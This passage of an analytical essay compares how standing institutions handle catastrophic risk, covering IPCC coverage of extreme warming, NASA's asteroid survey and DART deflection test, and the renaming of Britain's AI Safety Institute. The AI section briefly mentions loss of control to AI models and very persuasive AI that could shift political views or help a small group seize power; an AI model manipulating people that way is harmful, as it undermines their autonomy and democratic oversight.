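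Emissions are an even worse measure of how many people will suffer. In 1991 a cyclone killed about 140,000 people in Bangladesh. The similarly strong Cyclone Sidr killed fewer than 5,000 there in 2007, mainly because the country had built shelters and a warning system. No emissions inventory records that improvement, although few climate policies have saved as many lives. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need at least 310 billion dollars a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received 26 billion from foreign governments and public lenders. Small island states have hardly any emissions to cut, but Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* quotes UNEP's warning that for them "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

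While Lövbrand and Stripple examine how the climate became a set of carbon accounts, the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme argues in *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023) that politicians and campaigners attribute too many other problems to climate change. He calls this ideology "climatism". It encourages people to blame a flood or a civil war on warming and overlook the bad drainage or bad government that made it so deadly. It can also lead governments to judge every policy by its effect on emissions. From 2001, for instance, Britain taxed new cars according to the carbon dioxide they emitted. This favoured diesel, whose share of new car sales rose from about 14 percent in 2000 to about half by 2012, and diesel exhaust worsened the air in British cities.

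Hulme is persuasive about individual policies like that one, but his argument is harder to accept as a description of politics in general. Governments that judged everything by its effect on the climate would not be heading for 2.8°C of warming.

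## The IPCC and the study of extreme warming

In June 1988 a conference in Toronto declared that the ultimate consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war". Later that year two UN agencies founded the IPCC. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Toronto declaration and argues that, more than thirty years later, scientists still know far too little about how bad climate change could get.

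Governments use the IPCC's warming estimates to help set their emission targets, so if the IPCC tended to play down the worst outcomes, governments would too. The accusation that it does so is easier to check than most accusations against standing bodies, because the IPCC's projections are public. Anyone can compare them with later events or count how often the reports discuss the worst outcomes.

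The panel does no research. Hundreds of unpaid scientists assess published studies in cycles of five to seven years, in three working groups on the physical climate, its impacts, and ways to cut emissions. Government delegates then approve each report's summary line by line. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but delegates can keep material out. The 2007 report, for example, left out an updated version of the "burning embers" chart, whose colours show how risks grow with temperature. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider later said that the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia had opposed it. The chart appeared in a journal in 2009 and returned in the IPCC's next report. Governments also choose the subjects of special reports.

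### Sea level and "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". Opponents of climate policy have long accused scientists of the opposite, exaggerating to win attention and grants. The paper gathered studies that compared IPCC projections with what had happened. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report. None of the projections included carbon from thawing permafrost, which holds roughly twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The main exception was the first report, in 1990, which forecast too much warming and too much sea-level rise.

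A good example is the treatment of ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report. The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia, and parts of it were changing much faster than the models predicted. The IPCC could have used the models with a warning, presented several rougher estimates, or called its figure a lower bound. Instead, it calculated what it understood, mainly the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers and ice surfaces, and assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the same rate. This gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The IPCC warned in the text that larger rises were possible but did not include them in the numbers. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

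Brysse and colleagues attribute such choices mostly to the culture of science. Scientists demand more evidence for startling claims than for unsurprising ones, and they suffer more for a false alarm than for a missed danger. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm late winter prevented it, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised no more press releases until NASA had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". However, several scientists who wrote the 2007 report defended their decision as the best judgement they could make at the time.

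RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued that the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, not a fear of drama. This fits the ice-sheet case fairly well, because the authors left out the process they could not model. Unlike a fear of drama, a preference for numbers would lead scientists to leave out poorly understood processes that slow warming as well as those that speed it up. But whichever explanation is right, an official planning a sea wall gets too low a figure if the missing process turns out to be large.

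Scientists have projected temperature more accurately than ice loss. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The understatement that Brysse and colleagues found therefore seems real but uneven, and it is worst where the physics was least certain.

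There is little sign that the IPCC understated these dangers to survive. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, did tell Brysse's team that industry's attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made later authors more careful. But the team found the same caution among geologists in the 1980s, who faced no threat from industry. Many of them resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs.

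The IPCC faced a clearer test in 2010, when it admitted that its 2007 report had wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Opponents exploited the error, and an outside review called for reforms. The panel's next report, in 2013, added rapid ice flow to the sea-level projections and raised the top of the range from 59 to 98 centimetres. If the panel had been protecting itself in the way critics of standing bodies expect, it would have retreated from alarming claims about ice.

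### Which temperatures the reports discuss

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) also looked for neglect, in *Betting on the best case*, by using software to count every mention of a temperature in degrees Celsius in six IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019. More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C. They compared the counts with the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's estimates of how likely each level of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million (the air now contains roughly 430), warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds chance but accounted for just over a tenth of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10 percent chance but accounted for less than 1 percent of mentions.

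The method is crude, as Jehn and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the high temperatures it counts have nothing to do with global warming. The 2014 impacts report mentioned 8°C only three times, and one of those mentions concerned local warming in the Arctic and another the temperature at which salmon do best. Counting such mentions understates the neglect, but other problems exaggerate it. Wagner and Weitzman estimated eventual warming, perhaps centuries away, while much of the IPCC's work extends only to 2100. Later research also narrowed the range of likely warming, as one of the authors conceded in an online discussion of *Betting on the best case*.

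The result also depends on the choice of 700 parts per million. Jehn and colleagues expected governments' stated policies to lead to about 550. They report that the mentions and the probabilities overlap at that level if one leaves out the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C. This is a large concession, because the paper's abstract calls higher warming "severely neglected".

Their second study is more informative because it follows the reports over time and so relies less on estimates of probability. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) counted about 11,000 mentions of temperatures in IPCC reports from the first assessment up to April 2022. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to temperatures above and below 2°C. The fifth, in 2013 and 2014, moved towards 2°C. In the sixth, only 14 percent of mentions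 were above 2°C, although policies at the time were leading to 2.5 to 2.9°C. Removing the special report on 1.5°C only reduced the share of mentions at 1.5°C from 49 to 45 percent, so that report was not the main reason for the shift.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of emissions scenarios (the imagined futures that modellers use) instead of temperatures, and their results give nearly the opposite impression. They found that the highest-emissions scenario accounted for roughly half of all scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of the fifth and sixth assessments, and concluded that extreme futures already get too much attention.

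Both counts can be right. A chapter may report crop losses under the highest scenario without giving a temperature, then mention 1.5°C several times when discussing the Paris Agreement. A study can also use the highest scenario without examining extreme warming, because even on that path the IPCC expects only about 2.4°C of warming by the middle of the century. Neither count measures how many researchers have asked what life would be like at 4°C.

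### The dispute over the highest scenario

The scenario is RCP8.5, or SSP5-8.5 in its later version. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Modellers designed it as a high-end case for a world without climate policy, but many studies presented it as "business as usual". Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, even though coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper. They thought warming of about 3°C was much more likely, and asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the expected one.

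Modellers have since largely accepted this. The highest scenario for the IPCC's seventh assessment leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.6 to 4.9°C in the three previous cycles (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), which describes the new set, still includes high scenarios to explore "high-end climate risks".

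In May 2026 President Trump wrote "good riddance" to RCP8.5 and claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted it was wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) points out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns scenarios and had made no such admission. Still, the episode shows why scientists fear overstatement more than understatement, since underestimating sea level does not draw this kind of public attack.

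Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, questions whether even the new top scenario is realistic. The campaigning blog Climate Code Red (2026) replies to the optimists that the total heating effect of human activity is already above the old worst case, although emissions are not. This comparison is weak evidence about 2100, because the old scenarios had hardly diverged by the mid-2020s. The blog's stronger argument is that emissions alone do not determine warming. In the new medium scenario, which resembles current policies, the central estimate of warming is 2.9°C in 2100, but Hausfather gives a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

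### Why attention moved to lower temperatures

Lower emissions forecasts came too late to explain the shift that Jehn and colleagues found, though they are a good reason to write less about 5°C today. The shift began in 2013, when RCP8.5 was new and hardly anyone had challenged it. Scientists have also narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but they ruled out low values as well as high ones, which should have reduced the attention to 1.5°C too.

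The dates are much more consistent with demand from governments. Governments adopted the 2°C limit in 2010, before the fifth assessment, and the 1.5°C goal in 2015, before the sixth. The Paris conference then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C. Small island states had pushed hardest for the lower goal, so the IPCC's sponsors were hardly asking for reassurance. The report said that 70 to 90 percent of tropical coral reefs would probably disappear at 1.5°C and almost all of them at 2°C. Kemp and colleagues themselves credit it with a "groundswell of public concern". In a count of temperature mentions, such a passage registers as attention to mild warming, although its readers found it frightening.

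The shift therefore reflects what governments wanted to know more than timidity among scientists. Caution better explains the ice-sheet numbers of 2007. But government demand also limits what the IPCC covers, because no conference has asked for a report on 3°C and the IPCC can only assess existing research. The fifth assessment noted that few researchers had estimated the total damage from warming above 3°C.

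### A research programme on catastrophe

*Climate Endgame* proposes to fill this gap. Kemp and colleagues call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme". They define global catastrophic risk as the probability that, within years or decades, a quarter of the world's population is lost and critical systems such as food are severely disrupted. They want research on the long-term behaviour of a very hot Earth, on famine, conflict and other causes of mass death, and on how one failure leads to another in fragile societies. Researchers would then combine the results in "integrated catastrophe assessments".

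Some of their evidence shows why a few degrees could matter so much. The four regions that grow most of the world's maize have a 7 percent chance of losing more than a tenth of their production in any year at 2°C of warming, and an 86 percent chance at 4°C. In a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate, only 189 discussed more extreme health effects or systemic dangers such as famine and war. Their evidence is weaker for the warning that two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070. It relies on a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth, which Burgess and colleagues consider implausible.

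Burgess and colleagues agree that scientists should study catastrophes but think talk of apocalypse has done harm before. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about forced sterilisation in several countries and China's one-child policy. They also point out that even under pessimistic assumptions, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100.

In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues distrust the economic models behind such damage estimates. They also distinguish high warming from catastrophe, since a fragile world might collapse at a lower temperature. The risk depends on emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and what people do about it. If each of these five has a 99 percent chance of not ending in catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent.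 But the 99 percent is only an assumption, and the five are not separate routes to disaster, because very high emissions would do much less harm if the climate responded weakly. The distinction between high warming and catastrophe is still sound, and it weakens both sides' counts, which measure attention to high warming rather than to collapse.

Another group of critics worried that studying the worst cases would make people give up. *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), also by Kemp's group, answers that reviews of hopeful and fearful messages have mixed results, and that one of the critics' own sources found worry to be the best predictor of support for climate action. That is a reasonable answer to the concern that people would give up, but it doesn't show that research on extinction would change any policy.

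J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig supported the research but doubted that it belonged in the IPCC. They suggested an independent scientific agency like the US Geological Survey. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp and colleagues concede that the IPCC is slow and that its consensus rules tend to produce "lowest-common-denominator outcomes". They still prefer it, because other countries might not trust an agency that belonged to one government. They have had another argument since April 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed everyone writing the official US climate assessment. An American agency for climate catastrophe would probably not have lasted long.

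### Tipping points on the IPCC's agenda

The sixth assessment had already moved some way towards the critics. Its 2021 volume on physical science gave the name "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes to events that are improbable or of unknown probability but could do great damage. Its summary, which governments approved line by line, said that ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean currents and warming well above the likely range could not be ruled out and belonged in any assessment of risk. For very high emissions it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, but added that a rise approaching two metres was possible because scientists understand ice sheets so poorly. The 2007 assessment had described this uncertainty but left it out of its numerical projections.

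Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to expand a proposed report on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. None of the panel's fourteen special reports had dealt with catastrophic climate change. In January 2024 governments decided that the only special report of the seventh cycle would be the one on cities that they had already promised.

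But tipping points did get a chapter in the outline of the next volume on physical science, which governments agreed at a meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025. The chapter covers abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and critical thresholds. The subject is well chosen, because modellers have dropped the coal-heavy future and the worst outcomes now depend more on how the climate responds than on how much people emit. The outline leaves the collapse of societies, the other half of *Climate Endgame*, to the working group on impacts, which may not take it up. The physical science volume will not appear before 2028. The United States may not take part in approving its summary, because President Trump's order to leave the climate convention also covered the IPCC.

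## Asteroid impacts: a narrow target that kept its catastrophic purpose

Astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids started with the objects that could end civilisation and turned later to those that could destroy a city. Climate scientists, by contrast, have mostly studied the likelier temperatures and put off studying the extreme ones. For years the astronomers' official task was little more than counting asteroids above a certain size, so this case is the hardest to reconcile with the criticism that institutions with narrow tasks neglect catastrophic risks.

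### From the dinosaurs to an act of Congress

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported unusually high levels of iridium in a layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had caused the extinction. If they were right, it could happen again, and in 1990 Congress asked NASA for two studies, one on finding asteroids faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

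The first study produced NASA's 1992 report *The Spaceguard Survey*, named after a similar project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. Astronomers were then finding a few near-Earth asteroids a month, so a nearly complete census of the large ones would have taken centuries. NASA estimated that an international network of telescopes could find up to a thousand a month and finish the census in about 25 years. The proposed survey would concentrate on objects more than 1 kilometre wide, because they posed the greatest risk.

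David Morrison, who had presented the plan to a committee of Congress, later testified that hardly anyone outside the committee had supported it (Morrison 2002, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars larger than the Earth. The magazine Astronomy (2025) calls this a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects over 1 kilometre across within ten years. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, or a fifth of the total.

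A 2005 law added a second goal, to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and made "warning and mitigation" of the hazard one of NASA's official purposes. In 2016 the agency set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run the searches, plan deflection missions and rehearse emergencies with other agencies. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) still defines planetary defence in terms of "the long-term survival of civilization". Over 25 years, officials therefore took on a wider range of asteroids and remedies while preventing catastrophe remained part of their stated purpose.

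### How finding an asteroid lowers the risk

To estimate the danger, scientists multiply the yearly probability of an impact by the number of people it would probably kill. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report from the American national academies, gives very approximate intervals between impacts:

| Width of asteroid | Scale of damage | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
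| 50 metres | Local | 2,000 years |
| 140 metres | Regional | 30,000 years |
| 300 metres | Continental | 100,000 years |
| 1 kilometre | Possible global catastrophe | 700,000 years |
| 10 kilometres | Mass extinction | 100 million years |

The yearly probability of a 1-kilometre impact is therefore 1 in 700,000. If such an impact killed a tenth of the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2010, 700 million people would die. (The council's model assumed that the smallest impact with global effects would kill a tenth of the population, and that an asteroid above 10 kilometres would kill everyone.) Dividing 700 million by 700,000 gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over a very long time, and almost every year has no deaths.

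Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can usually calculate its path for the next century. If it is going to miss, it drops out of the sum. So as long as none of the known asteroids is on course for the Earth, the remaining risk is the original figure multiplied by the share not yet found:

| Large asteroids found | Share not found | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
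| 85% | 15% | 150 |
| 90% | 10% | 100 |
| 95% | 5% | 50 |

A survey doesn't change an asteroid's path. The council compares it to looking both ways before crossing the street, which doesn't affect the cars but is still how people avoid them.

The council's own, more detailed calculation gave over 1,000 deaths a year before Spaceguard and 91 a year with 85 percent of the large asteroids found. About half of the 91 came from smaller asteroids and half, around 45, from large ones not yet found. That is well below the 150 in the table, probably because the biggest asteroids are the brightest and astronomers find them first. Better telescopes explain only part of the improvement. Chapman (2004) had expected about 150 deaths a year even after astronomers reached the 90 percent goal, and the council's figure was lower partly because it assumed less damage from tsunamis and fewer mid-sized asteroids.

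These numbers depend on some guesswork, because nobody knows how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. The council assumed 1.5 kilometres in its model, while one earlier study had suggested 2 to 3. Still, the direction of the result is clear. The survey has also progressed since 2010. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids over 1 kilometre, about 95 percent of the total, and had about 50 left to find. They had found 11,373 of those over 140 metres, about 45 percent, and had about 14,000 left to find.

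### Pushing an asteroid

Finding an asteroid on a collision course is little use if nobody can do anything about it. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The pair made a good target because astronomers could time the smaller asteroid's orbit from Earth before and after the impact. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, from just under twelve hours. In November 2026 the European spacecraft Hera arrived to inspect the damage. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that a crater the size of a stadium had flattened one face of Dimorphos, while other areas looked unchanged.

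DART changed the speed of the asteroid Dimorphos by less than 3 millimetres a second. A push that small can save a city if it comes early enough, because it slightly changes how long an asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, and the asteroid gets further ahead of or behind its old schedule with every orbit. With the same change in speed, an asteroid would take about 25 years to shift from its old position by the Earth's radius, so deflection depends heavily on the survey finding asteroids early. Because the change was so small, DART does not show that anyone could stop a 1-kilometre asteroid, which would weigh nearly 300 times as much as Dimorphos. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no deflection spacecraft was standing ready even for smaller asteroids.

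### The alert over 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid later measured at about 61 metres wide. Calculations soon showed that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's rules require its planetary defence office to start notifying the White House, Congress and other agencies when an object more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1 percent chance of impact. The asteroid crossed the 1 percent threshold on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The probability peaked at just over 3 percent on 18 February and was close to zero within a week.

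The estimated chance of an impact rose before it fell, which looked alarming but was normal. Early observations only narrow an asteroid's future position to a long strip of space. Suppose the strip is 1.3 million kilometres long and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies inside it. If every position in the strip is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1 percent. If better observations shorten the strip to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 percent. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing, as it will in most alerts of this kind.

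*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) still gave a 4.3 percent chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon and dig a crater about a kilometre wide. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) put its passing distance from the Moon at about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800. The new orbit also ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next hundred years.

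The office handled the sudden attention well, largely because officials had set the threshold for a warning years before. In January 2025, they didn't have to decide whether a 1 percent chance of impact justified alarming the public, or whether a false alarm would embarrass NASA, as its warning about Arctic ozone had in 1992. Defenders of standing bodies can fairly cite this as an example of routine work leading to a warning when new facts justified one. But it was an easy test, because no sponsor wanted the asteroid kept quiet. The attention also didn't bring secure funding. Three months after the scare, the administration's budget request proposed cancelling a mission to Apophis, a much larger asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029.

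### Late, and incomplete

NASA reached the 1-kilometre goal about three years late, in 2011, and missed the 2020 deadline for 140-metre objects. The share of these smaller objects found rose from 24 percent in September 2014 to 45 percent in April 2025. At that pace, astronomers would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids and look closer to the Sun, should bring the date forward to around 2040. But a funding shortage delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from 1 billion dollars to 1.6 billion. Engineers were still preparing its sunshade in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

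A clear, popular and measurable goal therefore did not guarantee funding. In 2010 the United States was spending about 4 million dollars a year on the search. The planetary defence office had 135.5 million dollars by 2023, mostly because it was paying for spacecraft, but in May 2025 it still had only one full-time civil servant in charge. The inspector general found that planetary defence had lost out within NASA's science programme, where many scientists preferred exploration missions to work with a practical purpose. The narrow target did make the failure obvious, because the search had reached only 45 percent, half of the 90 percent goal.

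NASA's new 140-metre threshold came from a 2003 study of how to remove most of the risk that Spaceguard would leave. An asteroid of that size would devastate a region but would not end civilisation, so a critic might suspect that NASA turned to smaller asteroids because it was running out of large ones, much as the polio foundation turned to birth defects. But bureaucratic self-interest seems an unlikely explanation for an office with one full-time official.

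Long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, are a more serious omission. They made up at most about 1 percent of the original risk, and no proposed survey could catalogue them, so it made sense to leave them out. But 1 percent of the original 1,000 deaths a year is 10, which is no longer trivial now that the total has fallen to 91. The National Research Council warns that comets may dominate the remaining unknown risk once the 140-metre survey is complete. They are large, and a few months to a few years of warning would be too little to deflect one with a gentle push like DART's.

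Very small asteroids could also contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth*, a statement from a 1993 workshop, warned that a government might mistake an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack during a crisis. The survey cannot find most objects of that size in advance. NASA now has an agreement with the US Space Force to report such explosions promptly. This is a sensible precaution, and it is unrelated to the percentage of asteroids the survey has found.

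### Weapons scientists and the misuse of deflection

Congress's second study of 1990 led NASA to sponsor a workshop on intercepting asteroids in January 1992. Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, hosted it. NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* covers technologies for tracking and homing in on asteroids, and for sending interceptors to "irradiate, deflect, or destroy them". Weapons scientists who had worked on missile defence had obvious reasons to want a new threat to defend against at the end of the Cold War.

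Felicity Mellor, a scholar of science communication, based a wider criticism on this in *Colliding Worlds* (2007). She argued that astronomers who promoted the impact threat told stories in which technology saves the world from a sudden attack, and that these stories brought them closer to weapons scientists and helped make war in space seem acceptable. The astronomers did have ties to weapons scientists, and the department that maintains American nuclear weapons still has a role in the national asteroid strategy. But these ties had little effect on what NASA did first. For many years it spent most of its small asteroid budget on telescopes, and when it tested a deflection method, the spacecraft carried no explosives.

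The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* in 1994 that anyone who can push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it, and far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. On the council's figures, the chance of a 1-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about 1 in 7,000 per century. If misuse of deflection technology were more likely than that, and the result equally bad, developing it would make people less safe. The case for caution gets stronger as the survey advances, because once 95 percent of large asteroids have been found and ruled out as threats, the chance of an impact by one of the rest falls to about 1 in 140,000 per century.

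Sagan and Ostro therefore favoured searching first and not building powerful deflection systems until they were needed. This still seems right for large asteroids. The danger of someone misusing small ones looks remote, because an attacker would need years of precise, visible work to cause damage that a missile could cause in half an hour. In the asteroid case, a narrower programme was arguably safer than a broad one, a possibility that critics of narrowing tend not to consider.

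### Why the count works

The percentage of asteroids found is an unusually good proxy for risk because it is one of the terms in the risk calculation. Missile launcher counts and AI model test scores are weaker proxies because nobody has a formula that converts them into a probability of war or of an AI catastrophe. The asteroid percentage is still imperfect, since it counts a 1-kilometre asteroid the same as a 5-kilometre one, but in practice astronomers find the largest ones first.

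Asteroids also do not change in response to being surveyed, whereas the superpowers responded to limits on launchers by putting more warheads on each one. New asteroids enter the Earth's neighbourhood so slowly that a catalogue stays useful for a very long time.

Finally, no industry or army gains from leaving an asteroid undiscovered. Astronomers around the world share their observations, so other teams can check an orbit within days. Apart from the cost of telescopes, NASA's planetary defence office has therefore rarely had to give its sponsors unwelcome news.

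## Britain's AI Safety Institute and its turn to security

Unlike NASA's astronomers, who can search for asteroids without anyone's permission, the officials who test AI models for the British government usually have to ask for access, because the most advanced models run on the computers of a few companies, most of them American. A body that depends on this access has good reasons to avoid subjects that annoy the companies or the ministers who fund it. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. To several critics, the institute seemed to be narrowing its work to suit its sponsors.

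### How a taskforce became a safety institute

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them warning that AI was improving faster and faster, that this would matter greatly for the state, employment and national security, and that the pace had surprised even them.

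In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose main job was to give Britain its own capability in large AI models and encourage people to use them. Safety became its main concern after the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June. Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that spring about a race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, "frontier" meaning the most capable models, and became the AI Safety Institute in November. Its first change of aim was therefore from an industrial purpose towards catastrophic risk.

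A government witness told a House of Lords committee that so much effort had gone into the institute and the Bletchley Park summit that ministers had ended up talking mostly about safety. The witness wished they could talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation". The committee's chair complained about the "continual name changes".

Sunak launched the institute at that summit, on 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A week earlier, Sunak had said in a speech that humanity might, in the most extreme and unlikely case, lose control of AI completely. But the government's announcement of the institute also covered more familiar problems, promising to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

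In a founding paper presented to Parliament the same month, the government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share information with other governments and researchers. The paper also stated that the institute was not a regulator. From the start, then, its brief covered a very broad range of harms but only a narrow set of remedies.

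### What ministers took off the list

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, and in a written statement to Parliament.

In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". He said that the institute would not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech, which his department was handling elsewhere. He launched a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. The contrast with the founding documents looks like this:

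| Harm | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Excluded, and left to other programmes |
| Misinformation | Named | Not mentioned, though free speech is excluded |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not singled out | Named, with a new team |
| Loss of control | Named as the most extreme risk | Kept, as risks "from the models themselves" |

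The last row matters most for catastrophic risk. Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that the government must not ignore the possibility of danger from AI models themselves as well as from the people misusing them. This passage comes near the end of the letter, after the discussion of criminals and cyberattacks. In the statement, he added that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with such risks.

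The two documents differ slightly on how much was changing. In the statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the government's launch announcement, which had used bias as its first example of a social harm. It more accurately describes the work of the staff, many of whom had come from AI companies and safety research groups and had put most of their effort into weapons, hacking and autonomous AI from the beginning.

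Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He feared that a narrower approach would neglect a range of harms that ministers had promised to tackle. The AI Now Institute in New York, which is critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the closer ties to defence and national security agencies. The letter describes several such ties, including one with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. A military that wants to use AI has an interest in how strict the tests are, and can keep the results secret.

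Birtwistle's objection is stronger because no other body had properly taken over the work on bias. Kyle pointed to his department's work on AI assurance (checks that a system is fit for its purpose) and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition that started in 2023 with about £400,000 of government money. The institute, by comparison, was spending tens of millions of pounds a year. Existing regulators could still act against a company whose software discriminated, because equality and data protection law also apply to AI. But no comparable team of government scientists was testing the newest models for bias.

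The issue therefore narrowed, but it is much harder to argue that the omission increased the risk of catastrophe. A biased recruitment tool can seriously harm thousands of people but has no way of causing mass death. Misinformation is a less clear case, because very persuasive AI might help a small group take or keep power. The institute kept working on that problem under another heading. Ten months after the renaming, its researchers and others published a very large study of how conversations with AI change people's political views.

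It is also unclear whether the institute narrowed its work to survive, though the timing is suggestive. In January 2025 President Trump ordered American policy to promote AI "free from ideological bias". On 11 February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. In his announcement three days later, Kyle excluded the subjects most likely to irritate the Trump administration and dropped the word "safety", which Vance had mocked, from the institute's name. The British government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services the same day.

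The institute's sponsor probably wanted the new name to change the agency's public image, as its staff were already doing most of what the name described. Kyle's government wanted AI to produce economic growth and good relations with American companies, and he opened the written statement with the growth plan. The events also fit the theory that institutions retreat from offending subjects after being threatened. That explanation is less likely, because the decision was a minister's and there is no sign that the institute faced closure if its officials resisted.

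### Research on loss of control after the renaming

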